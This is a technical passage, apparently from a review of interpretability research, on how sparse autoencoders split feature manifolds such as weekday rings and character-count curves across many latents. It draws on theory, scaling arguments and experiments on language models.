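### Rays and dimensions

The same reasoning suggests roughly where the splitting ends. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies L1 autoencoders with non-negative activations and any kind of data. Whenever two latents with different directions fire on one input, a single latent pointing along the sum of their contributions could give the same reconstruction with less total activation. With enough latents, the best solution can therefore assign one to each ray of data, a half-line starting at the constant vector b. Points on a ray can share a latent because they differ only in their distance from b, and points within λ of b need no latent.

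Dorrell tested this on cross-shaped data in the plane, using a dictionary with 30 latents. Only four became active, one for each arm. A cross and a circle span the same two dimensions, but the cross has four rays and the circle has infinitely many. So under an L1 penalty, the number of latents that can be useful depends on how many rays the data occupies and is not determined by the feature's dimension.

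Weekdays fall between these two shapes. If the activation for every mention of a day lay exactly on one of seven rays, an L1 autoencoder with enough latents would minimize its loss with seven, one per day, whether or not the language model used the days as a circle. Real activations scatter around these rays, so the autoencoder can split the days further.

Dorrell also shows that another latent cannot lower the loss once every reconstruction is within λ of its target. On a full circle, the worst-placed point between n evenly spaced directions has an error of λ/cos(π/n), which is always more than λ. With λ = 0.1, the error is 0.141 for 4 directions and 0.101 for 24. Adding directions can therefore always lower the loss on a perfect circle, but the gain soon becomes so small that other pressures in training could easily outweigh it.

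### The encoder and the radius

Dalili and Mahdavi's L1 result assumes a single feature with a fixed radius, values spread uniformly over the whole sphere, and optimal codes, which are the activations that minimise the loss for each input. A real autoencoder must compute its activations in one step with its encoder, so its loss is at least as high. The result therefore concerns the lowest loss that a set of decoder directions permits, which a trained autoencoder may not reach.

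The assumption matters more for a fragmented dictionary than for a compact one. With decoder directions along the axes, the optimal code subtracts λ from each coordinate and replaces negative results with zero, which a ReLU encoder can do exactly. With many directions around a circle, a latent's optimal activation peaks sharply at its own direction and falls on both sides. A single ReLU latent produces a rounded bump instead, so it can only approximate the optimal code, and some of the theoretical saving may be lost.

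The gap between optimal codes and those a trained encoder produces can matter when the radius varies. With optimal codes, the argument applies separately at every radius above λ√d, so a mixture of radii should still favour extra directions. But when Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on toy shapes, the autoencoders tiled a circle of fixed radius but not shapes whose radius varied. This is probably because a ReLU latent uses a threshold to isolate a narrow arc, and a threshold high enough to do this at large radii would prevent the latent from firing at small ones.

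### TopK autoencoders

TopK training does not penalize the size of the latent activations, so the L1 result does not establish that a TopK autoencoder also prefers extra directions. At the 45-degree point, two axis latents together give zero error, and so does one diagonal latent. If two latents may be active, the loss is the same for both options. Only the limit on active latents can favour the diagonal latent. That limit applies to the whole activation vector, so a latent saved on one feature can be used for another, and the number of active latents each feature receives depends on competition between features.

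Dalili and Mahdavi tested the effect of the budget on planted data, synthetic activations whose features they knew. They assigned each of 256 features a subspace of 1 to 16 dimensions within a 768-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of four features plus noise with an average squared size 1% of the signal's. All the features were equally common and had the same average squared size. They trained TopK autoencoders with 4,096 latents on about 12 million activations, with L0 set to 64 or 32, and used three random seeds for each setting.

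To measure fragmentation, they projected each latent's contribution onto the feature's subspace, using only inputs on which the feature was active. They then counted the latents needed to account for 90% of the total squared contribution. They also measured how much of the variance within the subspace the autoencoder explained.

| Dimensions of the feature | Latents, L0 = 64 | Latents, L0 = 32 | Variance explained, L0 = 64 | Variance explained, L0 = 32 |
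|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 92.6% | 47.1% |

With the larger budget, the autoencoder used about two latents per dimension for features of every size, as expected from a compact solution without negative activations. Dorrell finds that for a single dimension under an L1 penalty, the optimum is also a pair of latents pointing in opposite directions if the variable is at its minimum less than half the time. So the 31.8 latents for a 16-dimensional feature are not evidence of tiling.

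Halving L0 from 64 to 32 barely changed the count for most features but raised it sharply for the largest. It rose from 31.8 to 646.8 for 16-dimensional features and stayed near 8 for 4-dimensional ones. If the features were spread evenly over the sizes from 1 to 16, four of them would have 34 dimensions in total on average, which is well within a budget of 64 but slightly over a budget of 32. The shortage would plausibly affect the largest features most because all features had the same average squared size, so an active latent recovers less of the signal when it covers one dimension out of 16 than one out of 4.

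Many of the latents counted in the figure of 646.8 must have counted towards several features at once. If feature sizes were evenly spread, there would be sixteen 16-dimensional features, and giving each its own 647 latents would take more than 10,000, over twice the size of the dictionary. Some latents may have belonged mainly to one feature and overlapped slightly with another. The large features did lose their compact representation, but the figure does not mean that each had hundreds of latents to itself.

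The covering bound did not require this outcome either. Split equally, the smaller budget would allow eight active latents per feature. A dictionary with two latents for each of sixteen perpendicular directions, one per sign, could then explain at least half the variance of every value, because the eight largest of sixteen squared coordinates always make up at least half of their total. The trained autoencoder explained only 47.1%, with far more latents. It may have used less than an equal share of its active latents on these features, or training may have reached a poor solution. The experiment therefore shows that a shortage of active latents can cause severe fragmentation in practice, but it doesn't confirm the bound's growth rate.

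It also doesn't show what TopK does when it has plenty of both active latents and spare directions. With the same even spread of sizes, two latents per dimension would take about 4,350 latents, slightly more than the 4,096 available, so hardly any were left for tiling. Dalili and Mahdavi provide more informative evidence from smaller synthetic examples. They placed a circle, a sphere and a helix in a 64-dimensional space with 5% noise, and trained autoencoders with 256 latents, of which TopK could activate four per input. A circle needs at most two active latents and the other shapes at most three, but TopK still produced latents that each responded to one region of the shape, as the ReLU autoencoder did.

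Neither proof explains this result, since the budget was sufficient and there was no L1 penalty. The noise may be the cause. A TopK autoencoder can reconstruct a little of the noise with any active latents that aren't needed for the circle. If the circle needs only one latent at each point, three are left to reconstruct noise.

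## How many latents one manifold absorbs as the dictionary grows

An extra decoder direction can lower the loss on a circle, but in a language model the same latent could represent some other feature. Michaud and colleagues therefore treat the dictionary as a fixed number of latents to divide among features. They worry that a few common manifolds could take up most of a large dictionary and leave rarer features with no latents. There may be a great many rare features. When Anthropic trained an autoencoder that found 13 million features, some of them represented neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude, its language model, also has information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah takes this as a hint that at least a hundred times as many features remain to be found.

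### Dividing the dictionary

Suppose that feature i occurs on a fraction pᵢ of inputs and receives nᵢ latents. Let Lᵢ(nᵢ) be the lowest average loss (error plus sparsity penalty) that this many latents allow when the feature is present. The problem is then to minimise

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, where n₁ + n₂ + … = N

The loss separates in this way if each latent fires for only one feature, its decoder direction lies in that feature's subspace, and the subspaces are orthogonal to each other. The first condition splits the sparsity penalty into one term per feature, and the other two do the same for the squared error, by Pythagoras' theorem.

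Real dictionaries do not meet these conditions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder. The second autoencoder broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into directions for science, fame and Germany, among others. Such a latent belongs to several features at once, which the allocation model does not allow.

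The model is simplest when every feature is either present at full strength or absent. One latent then lowers a feature's loss from 1 to λ, and further latents don't lower it any more. The best allocation therefore gives one latent to each of the N most common features, so doubling the dictionary doubles the number of features found. If frequencies fall as a power law, with pᵢ proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the loss from features not yet found falls as N^(−α).

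Additional latents can keep reducing the loss on a manifold. Michaud and colleagues model this by setting Lᵢ(n) = n^(−β) for every feature, where a small β means the loss falls slowly over a long range. The mathematics then matches that of Ari Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which explains why a neural network's error falls as a power law as the network grows.

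### Two regimes

In the best division, the last latent given to each feature saves the same amount, since otherwise moving a latent would lower the loss. That saving is about pᵢβnᵢ^(−(1+β)), so

nᵢ ∝ i^(−γ), with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

The features found are those whose share is at least about one latent.

If β is greater than α, γ is less than 1. The sum of i^(−γ) then grows without limit as features are added, so the most common features take up a shrinking share of the dictionary. The number of features found grows in proportion to N, and the loss falls as N^(−α), the same rate as without manifolds.

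If β is less than α, γ is greater than 1 and the sum converges. The most common features then keep a fixed share of the dictionary, however large it becomes. Writing nᵢ = κi^(−γ), κ grows in proportion to N, and the last feature found is the one for which κi^(−γ) = 1. It follows that

features found ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

and the loss falls as N^(−β).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 1.05/1.5 = 0.7. An SAE with 100 times as many latents finds about 25 times as many features, because 100^0.7 ≈ 25. In this example, an SAE with a million latents finds about 7,500 features, and one with 100 million finds about 190,000. The most common feature takes up about a third of the dictionary at either size.

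A single manifold can absorb most of the dictionary. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which the loss on the most common feature fell as n^(−β), where n is the number of latents representing it, and every other feature needed one latent. When β was far below α, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, so about 97 million latents went to the manifold. A β of 0.05 reproduces this figure. The last latent on the manifold then reduces the loss by 0.05n^(−1.05)p₁, and the last of the D other features represented reduces it by D^(−1.5)p₁. With 100 million latents in total, these are equal when D is about 2.9 million.

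Engels and colleagues found the weekday ring in a GPT-2 autoencoder with 24,576 latents. At that size, the same calculation gives about 6,900 features, or 28% of the dictionary, compared with 3% at 100 million latents. An autoencoder of ordinary research size could therefore seem to work fairly well even if much larger ones would waste nearly all their latents.

### The loss on a single shape

The simulation assumes that the loss on a manifold keeps falling as a power law out to tens of millions of latents. To measure real loss curves, Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on one shape at a time. On a circle of radius 1, they compared 4, 8 and 24 latents. With more latents, the decoder directions packed more tightly around the circle, each latent fired on a shorter arc, and the total loss fell slightly. The circle could absorb dozens of latents before the loss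 levelled off.

This agrees with the calculation for evenly spaced directions, where 24 directions were enough to come within about 1% of the lowest possible L1 loss. A circle of fixed radius can be split across many latents, but it is unlikely to absorb millions of them.

Higher-dimensional spheres can absorb more latents. With six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, and its slope between 100 and 10,000 latents gave a β of roughly 0.05, the value used in the example above.

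That estimate is probably too low, because the loss has a floor above zero. These experiments used λ = 0.1, at which a point at radius 1 has a loss of at least 0.0975 even if a latent points straight at it. In seven dimensions, 14 latents along the axes can reduce the average loss to about 0.20, so unlimited tiling could at most halve it. The allocation depends only on the part of the loss that more latents can remove. A slope fitted to the whole loss understates how fast that part falls, and Michaud and colleagues do not mention subtracting the floor. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in scaling laws fitted to trained autoencoders.

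### When the radius varies

Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment with points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the origin. The loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. They consider this probably the best argument against runaway tiling, since Engels and colleagues observed that real rings vary in intensity.

If the activations were optimal, the L1 penalty would favour extra directions even when the radius varies, so the one-layer encoder is the most likely explanation for the plateau. This is an inference that Michaud and colleagues did not test.

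A ReLU latent fires when the input's component along its encoder direction exceeds a threshold τ. In a plane, it therefore fires on a half-plane. On a circle of radius r, it fires within an angle of arccos(τ/r) on either side of its encoder direction.

| Threshold | Firing angle on either side, r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 90° | 90° |
| 0.45 | 26° | 63° | 77° |
| 0.71 | never fires | 45° | 69° |
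| 0.97 | never fires | 14° | 61° |

A latent fires over the same arc at every radius only if its threshold is zero, and that arc is always half the circle. Doubling the input then doubles every activation, so four latents along the axes work equally well for weak and strong examples. A narrower arc requires a positive threshold. A latent tuned to fire within 14° of its direction at radius 1 would miss the weak examples entirely. On the strongest examples, it would fire over a third of the circle, along with many of its neighbours. Tiling therefore loses most of its advantage when the radius varies this much.

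Michaud and colleagues found the same plateau with JumpReLU autoencoders. A JumpReLU latent outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged, whereas a ReLU latent subtracts the threshold from everything it passes. The JumpReLU latent can respond in proportion to a feature's strength once it fires, but the boundary of the region where it fires is still a straight line. The plateau remained, which suggests that this boundary is the obstacle, although the JumpReLU experiments also used a different sparsity penalty.

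If so, TopK autoencoders may behave differently. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that ReLU and JumpReLU latents fire on half-spaces, while TopK latents fire on regions separated by angle. If the encoder has no constant terms, doubling an input doubles all the values that TopK ranks, so their order stays the same. TopK latents could then each fire on a narrow wedge at every radius, and together tile a shape that a ReLU autoencoder would not. Michaud and colleagues did not run this experiment with TopK.

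A better encoder might also bring tiling back. A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an online post that preceded the paper by Leask and colleagues, argued that a one-layer encoder is too weak to find good sparse codes. The reply was that simplicity can be an advantage, because a language model must be able to extract its own features easily. If the explanation here is right, the weak encoder also helps by preventing some of the fragmentation that the L1 penalty rewards.

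The plateau may also depend on how much the radius varies, which was fourfold in the experiment. If the radius stayed between 0.9 and 1.1, a threshold of 0.8 would give arcs of 27° to 43° on either side of each latent, narrow enough for moderate tiling.

### Estimates from trained autoencoders

Michaud and colleagues do not know which regime real autoencoders are in, but they offer rough estimates of α. They ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope autoencoders by how often they fire, plotted firing frequency against rank on logarithmic axes, and measured the slope between the 100th and 10,000th latents. The slope was −0.74 for the autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for the one with about 32,000. If each latent corresponded to one feature, they say, this would imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7.

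That step conflicts with their own definition. Frequencies proportional to i^(−(1+α)) have a slope of −(1+α), so the measured slopes give α = −0.26 and α = −0.43. Both are below any positive β, which would put these autoencoders in the regime where the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents.

Another estimate of α, which they call highly speculative, comes from how quickly language models improve as their parameter count grows. Published exponents for this improvement are 0.07 and 0.34, and α might be similar if features correspond to the units of skill a model acquires as it grows. With β held at 0.05, the estimates have very different consequences.

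| Basis for α | α | Increase in features found from 100 times more latents |
|---|---|---|
| Firing frequencies, as Michaud and colleagues read them | 0.5 to 0.7 | 17 to 25 times |
| Firing frequencies, by their definition of α | −0.43 to −0.26 | 100 times |
| Language-model scaling, higher exponent | 0.34 | 37 times |
| Language-model scaling, lower exponent | 0.07 | 92 times |

Tiling would itself flatten the frequency curve, because it replaces one latent that fires often with many that fire rarely, so the corrected reading does not prove that real autoencoders are safe. In the simulated case with one manifold, α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the manifold would take about 11,300 of the 16,384 latents. If only one fired at a time, each would fire on about one in 11,300 of the manifold's occurrences. Between the 100th and 10,000th latents, frequencies would fall about elevenfold, for an average slope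 of about −0.5, even though the features' own slope is −1.5. The measured slopes are therefore compatible with either regime. The shape of the curve would be more informative, since a heavily tiled manifold should produce a long flat stretch of latents with similar frequencies.

In the model, the total loss falls with an exponent equal to the smaller of α and β, so measured losses provide a check on β. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.18 with 50 active latents. Zaher and colleagues fitted 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders across every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and at a similar relative depth their exponents were within about 0.03 of that value. In GPT-2, Leask and colleagues recorded squared errors of 2.72 with 768 latents and 1.14 with 98,304, which gives an average exponent of 0.18 over the whole range and 0.12 over the last three doublings. These exponents describe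 reconstruction error at roughly constant sparsity, which is only part of the loss in the model, but they are all well above 0.05, which makes it less plausible that features with a β of 0.05 dominate in these layers.

Zaher and colleagues also found that the exponent depends on geometry. They trained TopK autoencoders on 150 synthetic manifolds whose dimension and curvature varied independently. For manifolds with seven or more dimensions, dimension was the main predictor of how quickly error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature was the main predictor of the error left at the largest size. The autoencoders reconstructed flat shapes almost perfectly. These results support the idea that Lᵢ depends on a feature's shape. In the Gemma models, however, they measured the geometry of a whole layer's activations, which cannot show how the latents are divided among features.

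The decoder directions give weak evidence too. In a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 262,000 latents, Michaud and colleagues examined the few latents with a neighbour above 0.97 in similarity, a possible sign of fine tiling. The nearest neighbour of each one was dead and had not fired once in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues speculate that training may have begun to tile a manifold and then killed latents that came too close together.

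The close neighbours in the image model Inception-v1 are also ambiguous. They came from an autoencoder with 7,680 latents and an L1 penalty. This penalty does little to discourage duplicates, because it is the same whether one latent carries an activation or two identical latents share it.

Finding few very close neighbours is stronger evidence against fine tiling of circles than against fine tiling of higher-dimensional shapes. If 10,000 directions are scattered at random over a sphere in seven dimensions, the typical similarity between nearest neighbours is only about 0.96, and evenly spaced directions are further apart. A search for pairs with similarity above 0.97 would therefore miss much of the tiling on the kind of sphere that absorbed the most latents in the toy experiments.

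### The same feature at different dictionary sizes

A more direct approach is to follow one feature as the dictionary grows. Bussmann and Leask trained eight autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents. In a comment on their post, one of them reported that a weekday latent in the smallest autoencoder had become several latents in the one with 49,152. Some fired on only one day of the week, and others on more than one.

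The original latent's direction was close to the average of the single-day latents. The average of points around a ring lies near its centre, so the small autoencoder probably represented that a token named a weekday but omitted most of the information about which one. Enlarging the dictionary therefore added the ring to what the autoencoder represented, as well as splitting it among the single-day latents.

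A reader described the plot as having seven points for single days and three for groups of days. If those were all the weekday latents, the large autoencoder used ten for the ring, compared with the four needed to capture its plane. That is clear fragmentation, but ten latents are a tiny part of a dictionary 64 times larger than the first. The reader had expected one latent to become three and then seven. According to the reply, the three multi-day latents belonged to the same large autoencoder as the single-day ones, so the plot showed no intermediate stage. This is an informal report about one feature at two dictionary sizes.

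The post also compared the whole dictionaries of its two smallest autoencoders, which had 768 and 1,536 latents. In the larger one, 657 latents had a similarity of 0.7 or less to every latent in the smaller one. Adding them to the smaller autoencoder reduced its squared error by almost 10%. Since the larger dictionary had only 768 more latents, most of the growth at this size seems to have gone towards new information. Some of that information may still have concerned old features, because a latent for Tuesday would count as new if it lay more than about 45 degrees from the general weekday latent.

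Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, tracks the number of characters so far on the current line of text. The count lies on a twisting curve that mostly fits in six dimensions. They used a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that works across several layers. Its dictionary was much larger, with 10 million latents, and they identified ten that represent the count. Similar latents appeared in dictionaries of other sizes, with some further splitting by line width. The number of latents representing this curve evidently did not grow in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

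Ten latents in six dimensions is also fewer than the two per dimension at which the toy autoencoders with varying radius levelled off. Yet these latents tile the curve. One fires when the count is between about 35 and 55, another when it is between about 45 and 65, and usually only two or three are active at once. A small number of latents is therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has captured a feature.

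## Capture, shattering and dilution in synthetic data and language models

Judging whether an autoencoder has captured a manifold requires knowing how many latents there are and which ones fire at each point. Bhalla and colleagues use both in their formal definitions. They apply the definitions to synthetic manifolds, where the right answer is known, and to Llama 3.1 8B.

### Three ways to cover a manifold

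Suppose a manifold lies in a subspace of k dimensions. (TopK's k is a different number, the budget of active latents.) An autoencoder captures the manifold at precision ε if some set S of at most k latents satisfies

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the manifold

The sum runs over the latents in S, and zᵢ(x) is the encoder's activation for latent i at x. The same set S must work for every point.

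Bhalla and colleagues divide tiling into two forms, shattering and dilution. In shattering, different points on the manifold activate nearly disjoint sets of latents. Each latent fires on its own patch, so a longer curve needs more latents even if its subspace has no more dimensions. In dilution, the active sets overlap heavily, but no group of k or fewer latents accounts for the whole manifold. For example, 24 latents would shatter a circle if each fired on its own 15-degree arc. They would dilute it if each fired on a 90-degree arc, with six active at every point.

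They consider dilution the real problem for interpretation. It preserves the manifold's shape, but the latents follow no single principle that would help someone find or read them.

The limit of k latents is slightly too strict for autoencoders whose activations can't be negative. It excludes the compass arrangement of four latents on a circle, which is a compact code by ordinary standards.

### When good reconstruction implies capture

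A tiled manifold can have a low reconstruction error, so low error alone is no proof of capture. Bhalla and colleagues give conditions under which it would be. Let μ be the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two decoder directions in the dictionary. Their theorem assumes that some k of the decoder directions span the manifold's subspace exactly, and that

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

If the reconstruction error is at most e everywhere on the manifold, those k latents alone reconstruct the manifold to within a constant multiple of e. The limit on μ is 0.33 for a plane, 0.2 for three dimensions and 0.09 for six.

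The proof compares two ways of writing the same point, one using only the k spanning directions and the other using the autoencoder's code, which may include latents outside that set. They differ by at most e. Directions that are far from parallel cannot cancel one another well, so the outside latents must have little total activation, and removing them changes the reconstruction only slightly. The bound on their activation contains the factor 1/(1 − (2k − 1)μ). For a plane, this factor is 2.5 at μ = 0.2 and 10 at μ = 0.3, so the guarantee weakens quickly near the limit of μ = 1/3.

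The theorem applies to orthogonal matching pursuit, an ideal search procedure that repeatedly picks the decoder direction that best matches the part of the input not yet reconstructed, then refits the coefficients of all the directions picked so far. Bhalla and colleagues call it an idealised sparse decoder, although in an autoencoder it would do the encoder's job. A trained encoder computes all its activations in one pass and may choose other latents from the same dictionary.

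The theorem also assumes a dictionary that training may not produce. Among any three directions in a plane, two lie along lines at most 60 degrees apart, so the absolute value of their cosine is at least 0.5, above the limit of 0.33. A single spare latent in the circle's plane therefore breaks the condition, and adding such latents lowers the L1 penalty. The compass arrangement also breaks it, because east and west have a cosine of −1. Matching pursuit doesn't need a west latent because it allows negative coefficients.

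### Forty-eight planted manifolds

To study trained autoencoders, Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic activations from eight types of manifold: circles, spheres, tori (the surfaces of doughnuts), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. Each type had six versions, such as helices of different pitch, making 48 manifolds. They centred each manifold, scaled it to the same average size and placed it in its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. They made each test activation by adding together one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, with almost no noise.

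The subspaces have 126 dimensions in total. There was just enough room for them to sit at right angles to one another, but the random placement made them overlap. The autoencoders had 512 latents, about four per dimension, and a compact code needs only two per dimension. That left about half the latents free for tiling, whereas the planted test by Dalili and Mahdavi with 256 features left hardly any.

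Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with nine budgets, from 3 to 25 active latents. Their main score, restricted R², is the share of a manifold's variance that a few chosen latents can reconstruct. To compute it, they took the inputs on which the manifold was present and picked n decoder directions one at a time. Each pick was the direction that explained the most of what the earlier picks had left of the manifold's true contribution. They then set all other activations to zero, decoded the rest, and calculated

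R² = 1 − (squared error in the manifold's contribution) / (its variance)

A value near 1 when n equals the dimension of the subspace indicates capture. The activations come from the full mixture of four manifolds, so a latent that also responds to the other three manifolds lowers the score.

Restricted R² was highest at a budget of about four, which allows one active latent for each manifold present. Only one of the nine budgets, 3, was below this peak. At that budget, at least one of the four manifolds had to go without a latent of its own, so manifolds shared latents, and each was spread over unrelated groups. At higher budgets, redundant latents fired at every point, so a small group carried only part of the reconstruction. The data had almost no noise, so noise can't explain this redundancy, though it might in Dalili and Mahdavi's smaller examples. A TopK autoencoder with a large budget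 has more active latents than it needs, and its objective doesn't penalize using them all.

Two further measures describe the change from one regime to the next. A manifold's support is the number of latents that fire on at least 10% of its points. This threshold should exclude most latents that belong to other manifolds, because any other given manifold is present on only about 6% (3 in 47) of the same inputs. A latent's spread is the average distance between the points where it fires, divided by the average distance between points on the whole manifold. Spread is near 0 for a latent confined to one patch and near 1 for a latent that fires everywhere. As the budget grew, Bhalla and colleagues found shattering first, then capture, then dilution. The low-budget regime fits their definition of shattering only loosely, because its latents were shared between manifolds instead of each marking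 one patch of a single manifold.

Restricted R² peaks at a budget of four, which is lower than one might expect. Four of these manifolds span 10.5 dimensions on average, so a code with one active latent per dimension would need ten or eleven. The groups that Bhalla and colleagues found by modelling which latents fire together were clearest at budgets of about 8 to 16, so the best budget depends on the measure. The peak in restricted R² is the best of nine settings, and even that setting may not achieve full capture.

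The score also undervalues compact codes without negative activations. Suppose four compass latents represent a circle perfectly. The procedure picks one for each axis, say east and north, and these reconstruct only the positive half of each coordinate, so R² is 0.5. After those two picks, nothing in the plane is left to explain, so the procedure does not favor west or south next. This lowers the scores more than it affects the comparison between budgets.

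In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) studied a manifold that a network had learned. They trained a small network with 16-dimensional activations both to add numbers modulo 53 and to reproduce a sparse list of eight numbers. For the addition, the network used two circles, which together form a torus in four dimensions. They then trained a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty and 28 latents on the network's activations. Twenty-two latents tiled the torus, although eight would have been enough to capture it. The other six represented the sparse list, which had eight entries. Michaud and colleagues had worried that a common manifold might take latents away from rarer features. This looks like a small example, though it comes from one autoencoder on a toy task.

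### Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues trained 25 autoencoders on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where activations have 4,096 dimensions, using 500 million tokens of text. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents. Four of the five architectures had a target of 64, 128 or 256 active latents, and the fifth, ReLU, used L1 penalties of various strengths instead. BatchTopK is a form of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch. Matryoshka autoencoders arrange their latents in nested groups, and the smaller groups must also reconstruct the input on their own. The main analysis included only the 16 autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance in activations.

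| Architecture | Trained | Kept | Variance explained by those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 5 | 2 | 86.7% and 96.1% |
| JumpReLU | 6 | 4 | 85.2% to 87.9% |
| TopK | 5 | 3 | 85.2% to 86.2% |
| BatchTopK | 4 | 3 | 85.8% to 88.3% |
| Matryoshka | 5 | 4 | 85.1% to 88.7% |

Most of the prompts for the manifolds came from sentence templates that vary one concept. The prompts covered 150 temperatures, 99 ages, 199 years, about 900 colours and 420 combinations of weekday and time. Restricted R² was then computed as before, with the activations from these prompts in place of the planted contributions.

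The score kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the dimension of the manifold's subspace, then levelled off. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that these autoencoders dilute the manifolds. They say that latents in this regime often outnumber dimensions by about ten to one, which would mean about twenty latents for a circle in a plane.

This count is probably somewhat too high. The weekday prompts also vary the time, so latents for the time would add to the total for the days, and the scoring procedure picks up opposite directions late, as it would for the compass. But the curve is an average over manifolds and architectures, so it could hide a few manifolds that some autoencoders do capture.

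Tuning curves, which plot a latent's activation against position on the manifold, give more direct evidence. Neuroscientists use similar curves to plot a neuron's response against the angle of an edge. Bhalla and colleagues plotted tuning curves over the years for each autoencoder's ten most important latents. The curves rose and fell smoothly over limited ranges and overlapped, as expected under dilution.

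Many of these latents did not correspond to a single stretch of time. In most of the autoencoders, some latents fired every ten years, on years with the same final digit, and others carried information about the decade. With this code, thirty latents could identify any of 199 years, using ten for the final digit and twenty for the decade. But Llama 3's tokenizer also splits a four-digit year into its decade and final digit, so that "1984" becomes "198" and "4". The latents may therefore reflect how the tokenizer splits a year at least as much as how the model arranges years in time.

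For the weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space around the ring, passed each one through the autoencoder and coloured it by its most active latent. The colours formed regions that roughly matched the days. TopK autoencoders cut the space into wedges by angle, while L1 autoencoders separated the regions with flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues would predict from how each type selects its latents. Because the shapes of the regions varied with the architecture while the model stayed the same, their exact borders are weak evidence about Llama itself.

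Different autoencoders represented the manifold more consistently than its individual pieces. Bhalla and colleagues matched the latents of different autoencoders as closely as possible and found that their decoder directions had little in common. Activations on random text matched only slightly better, but activations on points from a particular manifold matched well. This could explain why separate training runs often yield different latents.

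### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The ten character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku are an unusually well-documented case of tiling, because Gurnee and colleagues also worked out how the model uses the count to predict line breaks in fixed-width text. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions held 95% of the variance among these averages.

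A linear probe predicted the count from a single direction with an R² of 0.985. That result alone might have suggested a one-dimensional feature instead of a curve in six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a straight line would store 150 values poorly, because the model would have to crowd them together or make some activations very large. Bending the line through more dimensions, as Olah suspected networks do, keeps neighbouring counts apart while keeping the activations similar in size.

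Latents for higher counts fire over wider ranges. Gurnee and colleagues compare the latents to curve detectors in the image model Inception-v1 and to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. They reconstructed the curve closely from these ten latents alone, with slight kinks near the decoder directions. The model relies on this subspace. When they replaced the count within the six dimensions, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly, and deleting the subspace greatly increased the model's error only where the next token was a line break.

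This case doesn't fit neatly into any of the three regimes. Both forms of tiling are supposed to involve far more latents than dimensions, and here there are only ten latents for six dimensions. However, the active latents change along the curve, as they do in shattering.

The ranges hardly changed with dictionary size, so Gurnee and colleagues call this division canonical in some sense. They suggest the start of the line anchors it, since no count can be lower. A circle has no such starting point, and its arcs may be less stable. Three latents show the splitting by line width. All three responded to counts of roughly 20 to 45, but one did so at every line width, one mainly on long lines and one mainly near the end of the line.

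Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the added complexity of explaining a model through such pieces. A line break can be explained correctly through either latents or curves, but the explanation through latents is needlessly complicated. It needs many connections, from latents for the current count and the line width to latents for the space remaining. The explanation through curves is much shorter. Certain attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens, rotate the curve for the count against the curve for the line width, so that the two line up when the end of the line is near.

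The latents still helped Gurnee and colleagues find the shorter explanation. The team had first tried to study line breaking with probes alone and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They learned from the latents which quantities to look for. They also note that the shorter explanation was possible because a count, unlike most concepts, is easy to measure.

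### Labelling single latents

Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the text that activates it most, or by having a language model do so. When a latent covers only a piece of a manifold, its label can be accurate and still miss the larger structure. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by Goodfire, the company behind the Llama study, gives an example from the temperature manifold. The latents at its two ends are labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments", with no reference to a temperature scale.

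Gurnee and colleagues had the same difficulty with the character counts. They saw dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could not easily tell them apart by reading the examples. The differences became clear only when they tested the latents on text with known line widths. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the analysis on openly available models. It also found latents with hill-shaped tuning curves, and the automatic labels for these latents often left out their role in counting.

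These reports make the problem credible, but they concern particular latents that the researchers already had reason to examine. The researchers did not measure whether labels are worse for pieces of a manifold than for ordinary latents, so the labelling methods may cause part of the problem.

### Steering with single latents

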